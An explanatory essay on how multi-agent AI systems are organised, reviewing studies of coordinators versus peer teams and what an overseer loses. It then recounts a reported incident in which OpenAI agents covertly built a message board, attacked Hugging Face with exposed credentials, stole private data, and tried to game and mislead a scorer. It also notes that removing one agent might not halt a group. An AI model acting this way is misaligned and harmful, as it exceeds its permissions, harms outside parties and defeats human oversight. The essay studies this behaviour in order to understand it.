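In this model, closer checking gives subordinates less reason to look for good projects, because they expect to be overruled more often. Subordinates whose aims differ sharply from their superior's may also tell her less, for fear of how she will use the information. The people at the top of a human hierarchy can therefore miss information even when the reporting lines work as designed.

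People do much of their work without commands. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on the management scholar Henry Mintzberg, who treated a supervisor's orders as one of five ways to coordinate. The other four are informal adjustment between colleagues and standardised procedures, outputs and skills. Shared training lets a surgeon and an anaesthetist who have never met operate together. Markets coordinate companies with no common boss, and norms such as queueing coordinate strangers.

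### Which reasons carry over to AI agents

| | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Adding workers | Employers have to recruit and train them | Operators can start more copies of a model |
| Changing roles | Usually requires retraining | New instructions may be enough |
| Sharing knowledge | Each person has to learn separately | Copies share weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned |
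| Reading | Slow | Fast, but only as much as fits in the model's context |
| Long exchanges | People forget, but keep learning on the job | Agents can lose track, and a fresh copy knows only what it can read |
| Mistakes | Differ from person to person | Copies often make the same ones |

Limited attention is a weaker reason for hierarchy among AI agents than among people, but it still applies. At 200 words each, the 1,199 reports on the board would total about 240,000 words, which is more than some models can take in at once, and as many again arrive the next day. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the overhead of communicating and coordinating often grew faster than the benefits. Information overload made some groups stop improving or get worse once they passed a certain size.

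Large groups of agents therefore still need filters and summaries, but perhaps far fewer managers. If one coordinator could handle 100 agents, a group of 1,200 would need 13 coordinators in two levels, compared with 202 in four levels if each could handle only seven. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* describes experiments in which agents formed hierarchies that deepened only from one level to two as groups grew from four agents to 64.

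Agents need loosely linked tasks as much as people do. Running more copies of Carlini's agents would not have helped with the Linux kernel until someone divided up the work.

The argument from expertise changes the most for AI agents. Talamàs (2025) notes that human know-how is hard to transfer and that each person has limited time to use it, whereas AI can scale. Ide and Talamàs (2025) add AI agents to Garicano's model in the published version of *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. In this model, a hierarchical firm made up only of AI agents is impossible, according to a Princeton University (2025) summary of a talk by Talamàs. All the agents have the same knowledge, so an AI manager cannot solve a problem that the agent below it failed to solve.

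This result depends on the agents being identical. An operator can create a reason to pass problems upwards by putting a more capable model above a cheap one, or by giving one agent records that the others can't see. New roles alone give agents much less reason to do this. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, eight agents invented 5,006 different roles, but a role such as tax specialist does not add to what the model knows about tax law.

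Extra levels of review also lose much of their value when the reviewers are copies of one another. Suppose each reviewer misses one fault in ten. Four independent reviewers would let through one fault in 10,000, whereas four copies with the same blind spots would let through one in ten. Real copies probably fall in between, since they can have different instructions and information.

The gap between formal and real authority remains, and may widen. A person who spends ten minutes on each decision can review 48 in an eight-hour day. If 1,200 agents each make one decision an hour, they make 9,600 in that time, so the person can review only 0.5% of them. Reviewing them all would take 200 people, almost as many as the 202 managers in the tree.

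AI could also help the people at the top. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* that powerful AI changes where control works best, because it can turn unwritten local knowledge into records and expand people's capacity to process information. A manager with such a tool might keep up with far more decisions. But if she relies on its summaries without checking them, some of her real authority passes to the tool.

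A small study by Chen and colleagues suggests that titles matter little among agents too. They varied which agent in a team was labelled "accountable". Moving the label affected the results only when the team's procedure passed the final product through the labelled agent, and then only because a different model was doing the work.

It is unknown whether close supervision discourages AI agents as it does people. A language model has no obvious reason to make less effort when a person may overrule it, so humans might be able to check agents closely without reducing the agents' initiative. But models could pick up similar habits from human writing and from rewards in training. It is also uncertain how readily agents would withhold information from a superior whose aims differed from theirs.

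### What an overseer loses without a chain

In the tree of 1,200 workers, the person at the top receives four reports, each condensing the work of hundreds of people. Someone who oversees a board gets the full record but has to find the important parts. An agent can summarise the record, but the overseer then needs a way to check the summary.

Summaries from human managers have gaps too. Simon observed that an outline has no place for links between details in different parts, so these links tend to get lost. Managers in a chain of command can similarly miss a problem that falls between two departments, even when nobody has concealed it. But Simon also warned that complex systems without a hierarchical structure may largely escape human observation and understanding. Replacing the chain of command with a board could therefore make the system harder for an overseer to understand, even if it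 gives them more information.

Without a human manager, an overseer also loses a person they could question. A manager can explain why a team rejected an option, admit to a doubt that was left out of the report, and be held responsible for the answer. An agent can answer questions too, but it may be a new copy that did none of the work and is reconstructing the reasons from the record.

Human staff also have loyalties outside the organisation, to a profession, a family or the law. In Simon's 1951 definition of authority, which Aghion and Tirole quote, a worker accepts a boss's decisions only within an "area of acceptance". In the tree, an illegal order from the top would pass through three more managers before reaching a worker. If each of these four people had an independent 20% chance of refusing or reporting it, there would be a 59% chance that at least one of them did.

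Agents can refuse orders too, but copies of a model may all refuse under the same conditions. If four copies always made the same choice, the chance would stay at 20%. This uniformity could make agents safer than people if developers trained the model to refuse such orders reliably, because every copy would then refuse.

Finally, a chain of command is slow, which gives people time to notice a mistake or object. A request that needs approval from four managers takes two days if each takes half a day. Agents on a shared board can post a plan, claim the tasks and carry them out before any person has read it. Delay does harm when a fault needs urgent repair, but a rule could make agents wait only before actions they cannot undo. By Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, the wait would also return some real authority to the overseer, who would have time to find out what she was approving.

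## Do AI agents work better with or without a coordinator?

To test whether a coordinator helps, researchers can give the same tasks to a single agent, a team with a coordinator and a team of peers. Teams usually use more computing power, though, which can raise their scores however the agents are organised. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) notes that studies favouring teams have rarely kept computing power equal.

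### Five arrangements on the same budget

One study that did is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The researchers, from Google and MIT, gave every arrangement the same instructions, the same tools and a matched budget of tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work alone, and a final step joins their answers together without comparing them.
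- In a centralised team, a coordinator divides up the task and checks the results, and the workers talk only to the coordinator.
- In a decentralised team, every agent debates with every other over several rounds.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but the workers can also send each other some messages.

The agents ran on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, of which the most capable were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tasks came from six benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. These are the average success rates on five of them:

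| Benchmark | Type of task | Single agent | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Work of a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Workbench | Common office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in real software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
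| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

The coordinator's one big success was in finance, where it could send one agent to read regulatory news, another to read company filings and a third to assess the effect on operations. But the decentralised team did nearly as well, and even the independent team beat the single agent by 57%. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from using several agents rather than from having a coordinator.

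In PlanCraft, every kind of team did much worse than the single agent. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, although only the third job was necessary. Coordination also used up the token budget. Across the benchmarks, a centralised team averaged 27.7 turns per task and a single agent 7.2, so the team had far fewer tokens for each turn.

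On the sixth benchmark, Terminal-Bench, which involves typing commands into a computer, a coordinator reduced the success rate from 34.4% to 27.8%. Each combination of model and arrangement attempted only 20 tasks on Terminal-Bench and 20 on SWE-bench Verified, so small differences on either benchmark could easily be due to chance.

The best-supported finding is that teams help less when a single agent is already good at the task. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to make results worse when a single agent's success rate was above about 45%. The decentralised team's small gain on Workbench is an exception.

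In centralised teams that mixed strong and weak models on BrowseComp-Plus, strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one, in all three model families. Operators may therefore get better results by using their most capable models as workers rather than as the coordinator.

### What the error figures measure

Kim and colleagues used the tokens in the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. They reported the result as an error amplification of 17.2 times for independent teams and 4.4 times for centralised ones. These figures appear to make a much stronger case for a coordinator, but they don't mean that independent teams made 17 times as many mistakes as a single agent.

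The difference in failed tasks is far smaller. On average, the single agent failed 53.4% of its tasks, the centralised team 53.7% (1.01 times the single agent's rate) and the independent team 63% (1.18 times). Error amplification did not significantly predict a team's success once the researchers accounted for other features of its coordination.

The independent team is also a weak comparison, because none of its agents checked anything. Decentralised teams had no coordinator either, but their agents challenged one another's answers, and their error amplification was 7.8. Much of the benefit attributed to central control may therefore come from checking, which peers can also do.

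Centralised teams did have some advantage in keeping track of information. Agents failed to use facts they had already established in 8.3% of cases in centralised teams, 11.2% in decentralised teams and 24.1% in independent ones. Coordination problems, such as misread messages and conflicts over tasks, were most common in hybrid teams, at 12.4% compared with 1.8% for centralised teams and 3.2% for decentralised ones. Adding a coordinator to a group of peers who already talk to each other can evidently cause confusion.

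### Agents that take turns

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, by Victoria Dochkina of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, comes down firmly against coordinators. It advertises 25,000 tasks and eight protocols, although its table of experiments adds up to 20,810 tasks and it reports detailed results for only four of the protocols. The most successful was one called Sequential, which works as follows:

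1. The experimenter puts the agents in a fixed order and gives them a task.
2. The first agent chooses a role for itself and writes its contribution.
3. The second agent reads the task and the first contribution. It then chooses its own role and either contributes or sits out.
4. Each later agent does the same after reading everything that the agents before it have finished.

Suppose AI agents are planning a company's move to a new security system. If the third agent finds a technical design and a budget already written, it can decide to plan the staff training.

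The three other protocols give the agents different information. Under Coordinator, one agent reads the task and assigns all the roles, and the others then work simultaneously. Under Broadcast, the agents announce the roles they intend to take before making a final choice. Under Shared, they all choose at once, knowing only which roles agents took in earlier tasks, so they often duplicate one another's work.

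In a pilot with eight agents running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, Sequential scored 0.724, Coordinator 0.640, Broadcast 0.510 and Shared 0.503. Dochkina then compared Sequential with Coordinator in groups of 16 agents. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sequential scored 0.875 and Coordinator 0.767. With two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, Sequential scored about 12% higher than Coordinator.

These results do not support the advice to drop hierarchy. The coordinator version came second in the pilot, well ahead of the two protocols that gave agents the most freedom, and Sequential depends on an order that the experimenter imposes. The coordinator also had an unusually hard job, because it had to assign every role before seeing any work. Agents under Sequential could read what the others had finished, which may explain their advantage. A coordinator that received reports and adjusted its plan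 might have done as well.

The scoring is another weakness. A language model graded each answer from 1 to 4 for accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness, then the total was divided by 16. Claude's two scores equal 14 and 12.3 points out of 16. Dochkina acknowledges that such judges may favour wordy answers and that no human evaluated the work. The tasks were also invented for the experiment. Nobody carried out the security plans, so a plan that sounded good could score well even if it would have failed. Kim and colleagues' benchmarks are a better test in this respect because the answers can be checked.

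Dochkina also concludes that weaker models do better with a coordinator, based on a comparison between groups of eight agents that chose their own roles and groups of eight with fixed roles. Claude scored 0.594 with free choice and 0.574 with fixed roles, while GLM-5, the weaker model, scored 0.519 and 0.574. This suggests that GLM-5 benefits from being assigned a role, but neither condition included a coordinator. With a coordinator, GLM-5 scored 0.713, compared with 0.800 under Sequential. GPT-4.1-mini also did better under Sequential.

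Chen and colleagues, whose July 2026 study tested the "accountable" label, also compared six ways of combining agents' answers. On school mathematics problems, agents that debated and agents that followed a plan each got 90% right, while agents that voted got 60%. But the best single model also got 90%, and no method clearly beat the best single model on any of the five benchmarks. The best agent to make accountable differed between model families, so a company that switched models might need to reorganise its agents. The study used only ten questions for each combination, so these results are no more than suggestive.

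### When peers beat separate agents

Two other comparisons with equal computing power also favour working alone. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes an experiment with four models and five team designs on multi-step reasoning problems. The single agent was almost always the best or joint best, which the researchers attribute to information being lost whenever one agent hands its work to another. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found no significant difference between a single agent and a structured team on 134 simulated household tasks. Even with two to three times as much computing power, the team only matched the single agent, with both scoring 73.9%.

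Teams have done better on long tasks where agents can see whether they are making progress. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley tested teams on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. All the agents had the same instructions and shared a workspace, with no roles or coordinator. A team of three solved as many games as 13 agents working separately, and a team of five solved as many as 33. The teams also solved one game that no agent solved alone.

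The benefits of teamwork took time to appear because the agents first had to put effort into coordinating. Park and colleagues leave open whether communication would help as much when feedback is rare or a matter of opinion. They also did not test a team with a coordinator, so their results show that sharing discoveries helps, but not whether peers share them better than a coordinator would.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, compared teams with and without a coordinator. Their agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, and spent 12 hours on each task, such as speeding up a program or tracing the source of pollution in groundwater. A program could score every attempt. In flat teams, ten agents shared a board where they posted what they had tried and how well it had worked. In managed teams, one agent assigned the work and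 collected reports, and the workers did not communicate with one another.

On the three tasks named in the paper, managed teams did worse than both flat teams and agents working separately. In the groundwater task, a flat team scored 76.5 on average, while the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4. Workers had to wait for the manager and could learn of each other's discoveries only through it.

This is the most direct evidence against a coordinator, but the experiment removed the shared board at the same time as it added a manager. The managed teams might have done much better if workers could still read each other's results, although Kim and colleagues' hybrid teams are a reason for caution about this.

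A coordinator can still help. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) found that teams with a lead agent that delegated work beat single agents on difficult programming tasks, at three to seven times the cost. The teams did not need the best model in every position. A mixed team of 17 agents scored within 1.4 points of a team of five strong agents and cost 70% less.

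### Why several small teams can beat one large one

Wang and colleagues also asked how best to use 100 agents. The agents could work separately, form one large team or split into ten teams of ten. If a program can pick out the best result, the expected score is roughly:

expected best score = μ + σ × a(N)

Here μ is the average score of one attempt, σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary, and N is the number of attempts. The factor a(N) grows slowly with N. If scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), it is 0 for one attempt, about 1.54 for ten and about 2.51 for 100.

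In one machine-learning task, a single agent scored 52.1 on average with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten scored 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula gives:

100 separate agents: 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7

Ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1

The teams win because working together raises their average result enough to outweigh the disadvantage of having fewer attempts. The formula predicts a lead of about 13%, and the measured lead was 17%. Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks.

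A single team of 100 agents gets only one attempt, so it needs a very high average score. But on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried teams this large, the average score fell when the team grew from 64 agents to 100, and ten small teams beat the large one by 8% to 30%. Agents copy each other's good solutions, which helps a small team but can lead a large one to settle on a single approach too early. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes.

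The large teams ran only one to five times at each size, so the exact size at which adding agents becomes harmful is uncertain. Other studies also find limits at modest sizes, though they measure different things. Kim and colleagues found that teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that groups of about eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent when building web applications. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, going from 64 agents to 256 raised costs 4.6-fold without improving quality, but those tasks were so easy that the smaller groups already scored 0.964 out of 1.

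### What ten times as many agents buys

Large groups may still be worthwhile if they finish sooner. According to Understanding AI, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports that most of the improvement came from increasing the number of agents from one to ten. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than ten or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

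Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, describes this trade-off with a parameter that economists use for human teams. If n agents work on a task, they finish it faster than one agent by a factor of:

speed-up = n^λ

Lambda (λ) measures how well work can be done in parallel. Ten agents are ten times as fast as one when λ is 1, and no faster when λ is 0. Economists call the loss of speed when λ is below 1 "stepping on toes", because people duplicate work or get in each other's way. Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is similar to estimates for people.

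Suppose that a single agent needs ten hours for a job:

| λ | Speed-up from ten agents | Time taken | Total agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 3.2 hours | 32 |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 2 hours | 20 |
| 1 | 10 times | 1 hour | 10 |

Each further tenfold increase in group size multiplies the speed by the same factor, as long as λ stays constant. A group of 100 would be ten times as fast as one agent at λ = 0.5 and 25 times as fast at λ = 0.7. It is far from certain that λ stays constant in very large groups. Better training could also raise λ by reducing how often agents get in each other's way.

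OpenAI has been working on training agents to work together. Noam Brown says that the company trained its earlier reasoning models to think alone, and that messages from other agents disrupted their work. He calls multi-agent behaviour very difficult to train and attributes most of the recent progress to more general and powerful models. Kim and colleagues mostly tested models from 2025 or earlier, so agents trained to work together may well do better than the ones in their study.

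In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had worked together for a few days and solved a famous mathematics problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The run provides little evidence about the value of large groups, because OpenAI did not try a smaller group for comparison. Such runs are very expensive. Brown credits the underlying model, saying "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent". He admits that he has no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, and says 1,000 might have done nearly as well. Ord estimates that the extra 9,000 agents would have made the work about three to five times as fast.

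If he is right, the agents mainly saved time. Park and colleagues' teams of agents solved a game that no single agent solved, which suggests that teams can sometimes also do what single agents can't. But that is one game, and a single agent might have solved it with many more attempts.

### Is the best arrangement also the easiest to supervise?

These studies recorded scores, costs and time, but none tested how well a person could work out what a group of agents was doing, change its course or stop it. Kim and colleagues came closest by counting contradictions and other errors in the agents' work, but they did not test whether a human overseer would have noticed them.

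The results suggest that teams of agents can perform well and still be overseen well. Under Sequential, each agent finishes before the next starts, so the record is in order and a person can step in between turns. This is slower, because 16 agents take 16 turns even if nobody interrupts them. The flat teams in Wang and colleagues' study kept their findings on one board and, within the first hour, began labelling them with tags such as WIN and FAIL. Those tags could also help a person skim the board, though they are only the agents' own account of what happened.

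Keeping teams small looks like the way to make oversight easier with the least loss of performance. Given enough time, ten agents seem to achieve most of what 100 can, and a person can follow ten more easily. A company in a hurry would still have a reason to run the larger group. Splitting 100 agents into ten separate teams limits how far a mistake can spread, but the overseer then has ten boards to read.

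A group's resilience could make it harder to oversee. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina removed the best-connected agent from groups of 32, and the quality of their work recovered within one round. This helps when an agent crashes, but it also means that shutting down that agent might not halt the group.

Training could widen this gap. If developers reward agents only for reaching a shared goal, training won't favour an organisation that people can follow. The Hugging Face incident raises the possibility that agents could also learn to contact one another without permission. Researchers could measure how much oversight suffers without a coordinator by planting the same mistake in a coordinated team and a team of peers, then timing how long a person takes to find it and stop the work.

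## How did about 1,200 OpenAI agents organise themselves in July 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test named ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a piece of hidden data, the flag, as proof that it broke in. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel, many of them for several days, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages anyway, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They had no common assignment, and nobody had appointed a coordinator.

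On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and three outside researchers published their own findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

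### A board that nobody designed

The agents sometimes had to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a store of software packages. The store did not isolate its users from one another, and agents could see traces of what others had fetched. On 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that it could create folders in the store, and late that evening it used a folder's name to ask other agents for ideas. It later called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task.

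Other agents found the message and replied in the same way. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the total had passed 70,000 messages and files. Like a termite's addition to the nest, the founder's folder changed what the next agents did when they found it. The founder apparently did not realise this, and believed that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment.

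The board soon held too much for agents to read easily. By the evening of 9 July, the list of top-level messages alone took up 14 megabytes. One agent created a folder as a personal mailbox, but nobody ever posted in it. About five hours later, another agent with the same problem created its own mailbox, apparently without having seen the first. An agent with the same task replied there, and other agents later copied the idea.

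Orders made up a small share of the agents' messages. Wijk and colleagues sorted the messages by their opening labels. Of those they could sort, excluding files, 53% shared information or ideas, 27% asked for something, and 10% reported results. Only 5% had labels for coordination, such as a claim, an assignment or a hold. The true share of orders was probably higher, because some assignments were labelled as replies.

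### The founder and its successor

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder. Its budget, the limit on how much work it could do before its run ended, was much larger. It also took the name PHASEONE, with a suffix that OpenAI has redacted, and asked the founder for its notes. The founder reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research and posted a compressed file of its findings and unfinished projects.

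Agents that run on the same AI model have little reason to defer to one another's knowledge, as economic models of hierarchy predict. But these agents differed in how long they could keep working, and that seems to have been enough for one to hand over to another. The founder was still running later that day, testing other agents' discoveries.

The successor decided early to delegate instead of owning every project itself. It complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and sent hundreds of assignments, most of them aimed at making it look as though agents had properly solved impossible tasks. During its active periods, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Its share peaked at about 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July, as it slowed down and other coordinators became busier.

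The successor also influenced agents it hadn't messaged directly, because agents often passed on parts of the work it gave them, as Smith's contractors did. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced back to the successor. The same share of the whole board would be about 360 agents, but with such a small sample, the real figure could easily be anywhere from about 15% to 50%, or 180 to 600 agents.

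### Recruiters, duplicates and changing leaders

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the run of the agent that tried them. One project, for example, tried to find out how OpenAI's software scored answers. The evidence would appear only after the agent doing the experiment had submitted its answer and stopped running, so that agent could not benefit from it.

Agent 49903 proposed this project on 9 July, and several agents near the end of their budgets tried it. Interest then faded until the successor made the project a priority. The successor put a series of agents in charge and told them to recruit others with little budget left. The recruits on 10 July made no progress. Early on 11 July, at least a dozen agents offered to help one recruit, whose experiment revealed part of the command that started the scorer. The agent that first had the idea dropped its attempt minutes before submitting,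 because it judged the risk to its own task too high.

Recruiters could be persistent. One agent promised to try an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its task, then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter told the agent that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. The agent, which had earlier reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective," appears to have given in. The recruiter could not punish a refusal, so it had to rely on argument and the agent's sense that it had made a commitment.

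OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on only 898 tasks, so an agent could often find others with exactly the same task. These agents called themselves exact duplicates and formed smaller "exact task teams" to share what they had tried. On the larger projects, dozens or hundreds of agents with different tasks worked together.

The attack on Hugging Face was one of these larger projects, and it had different leaders. It began when the founder asked the board for access to a restricted dataset. On 10 July, agent 38148c found working login credentials, probably after another agent, MARB051, gave it the job. The agents used exposed credentials and software flaws to take control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and copy private data.

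MARB051 set up a place on the board for the project. As the project grew, agents specialised in "lanes", each covering one part of the work, and coordinators such as JAN183411 and LILY assigned other agents to them. JAN183411 became a coordinator after making an important breakthrough. The successor sent some assignments but was not one of the attack's main coordinators. It seems to have lost interest when agents found no link between Hugging Face's systems and its own task.

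### HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP

Agents that shared files and tools developed a few one-word rules to avoid undoing one another's work. They used HOLD to tell others to wait or leave something alone, and STOP to call off an activity. An agent could also announce a plan and invite a VETO. They called the agent responsible for a file or project its owner. The store enforced none of these rules, and any agent could post under any name.

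In one case, the rules worked much as a careful designer would have wanted. A team had agreed that only one agent, B, would write to a shared file. The file vanished and B did not answer. Another agent, D, had a copy but hesitated, asking itself, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" The team had no rule for when an absent owner loses its claim, so D looked up how a teammate had handled an earlier absence and used that as a precedent. It announced a countdown, waited for any veto and then restored the file. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over.

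Other agents formally followed the rules but gave no one a real chance to object. One announced a higher-stakes plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied in time. Another agent discovered that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD, and could not tell whether this was careless or hostile. An agent still observing a HOLD noted that many others were violating it.

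The agents also continued to duplicate work and make mistakes. When they tried to predict the occasional resets of their computing environments, some announced patterns based on little evidence, and others prepared for resets that never came. The successor made a single agent responsible for the problem, but that agent made no significant progress.

By 13 July, identity had also become a problem. One agent admitted to accidentally posting under another's name and setting off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign messages with cryptographic keys, which let others check whether messages came from the same agent. Nineteen agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages that day. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

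### Agents that held back

A few agents objected to the attack. One recognised another agent's activity as malicious and decided not to take part. A second refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, although it kept using credentials it had no right to.

The board's rules also prevented at least one harmful act. An agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset through a compromised account, and asked the others to approve or veto the idea. 38148c vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. But 38148c also found the Hugging Face credentials. A veto could block one method without challenging the purpose of the whole project.

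Wijk and colleagues searched all the agents' transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some thought it wasn't their job, some saw no way to do it, and others took their concerns to the board as if it were the proper authority.

Few of the agents already on the board refused to join the attack. Of the 533 that had been there for at least four hours when it began, over 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly. Some of the others may have been busy with another project rather than refusing.

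### Why the agents joined

Most of the agents that found the board were stuck. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. That makes an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

No model has solved 22% of the tasks, but those tasks are not necessarily impossible. ExploitGym estimates that in a larger share, 30% to 40%, an agent cannot retrieve the flag through the intended flaw. One likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI's version of the test did not check which route an agent had taken, so a model could pass some of these tasks another way.

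Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would inspect their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its flag. OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flag. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to get past a check that did not exist. Many shared this mistaken belief, and the board helped spread it to newcomers.

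This belief gave agents with different tasks a common interest, because a way to fool the scorer would help all of them. Some learned to make their own records misleading, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small tests of this. The attack on Hugging Face served mainly to find out more about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to sort the reasons that appeared in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

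| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared tools or credentials | 66 |
| Explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Follow an assignment or take a share of the work | 25 |
| Reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Help other agents or strengthen the group | 21 |

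The researchers did not have time to check these labels in detail, but only a quarter of the agents appear to have joined even partly because of an assignment or an agreed division of labour. Many were vague about how the attack would help them. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Agents also helped one another when they stood to gain nothing. They shared discoveries freely, explicit trades were rare, and Wijk and colleagues did not notice any free riders. Some agents described their help as altruistic. The sacrifices are weaker evidence of altruism than they appear, because many of the agents that made them believed they would fail anyway. One agent hesitated because it had a very large budget left, then decided that its own prospects were already close to zero.

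The way OpenAI marked the test may also have encouraged cheating. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors pointed out that an agent received the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*. An agent that expected to fail therefore lost nothing by trying to cheat. Knox thinks this was probably one of the causes. The marking explains why a stuck agent would cheat, but does less to explain why it would spend its last hours helping unfamiliar agents.

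### How the messaging arose

OpenAI traces the messaging to the way it trained its models. It gives them a tool for starting a few helper agents, dividing up work and exchanging information, and they learn that collaboration is worthwhile. OpenAI believes the models applied this lesson in settings without the tool.

Agents sometimes left notes in a shared system to aid their own memory or to test how the system worked. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they were not the only ones using the system, and started to reply. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking any other agent to upload it. Others soon found such notes and added their own.

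OpenAI replaced the store with a fresh copy on 6 July, which erased the old messages. But it had already trained a new research model while the earlier board was in use. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on this model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The July agents could not read the old board, but they may have learned the habit of looking for one, and they started again in less than two days.

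OpenAI also trained the research model to be highly persistent. The longer an agent could reason about its task, the more likely it was to end up on the board. In some training exercises, agents had earned rewards for finding and using tools that OpenAI did not intend them to have.

The evidence for OpenAI's explanation is suggestive. Its staff reviewed one of the research model's training runs and found that the rate of unauthorised messaging stayed roughly constant, while serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply. This is consistent with training having rewarded such exchanges once they occurred, but it does not show that the collaboration tool started them. To test that, OpenAI could train a similar model without the tool and see whether its agents still looked for one another.

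### A hive, a hierarchy or copies that found one another

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher whose organisation, Evitable, campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, compares such groups to bees. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, he says the members of a colony work for the hive and may be better seen as having one mind.

The agents' conflicts suggest that they did not share a single mind. They overwrote one another's work, delayed when others wanted a sacrifice, and suspected one another of impersonation. They also signed their messages, which a single mind would have no need to do. They did speak of a collective, take risks for it and understand terse messages that would have baffled an outsider. But agents running on the same model and working on similar tasks could understand one another without having a single mind.

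Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* describes almost the opposite, a "sprawling hierarchy" in which the successor was the "new boss". The group did contain hierarchies. Coordinators assigned work, the agents below them divided it up, and recruiters brought in volunteers.

"Boss" is a misleading name, though, for an agent that sent only a tenth of the assignments and did not lead the group's largest operation. No agent was in charge of the whole group, and coordinators could not force other agents to follow them. The records show a group of peers in which new coordinators kept emerging. Several chains of delegation existed at once on a board that everyone could read, and an agent that led one project could take direction from others in another.

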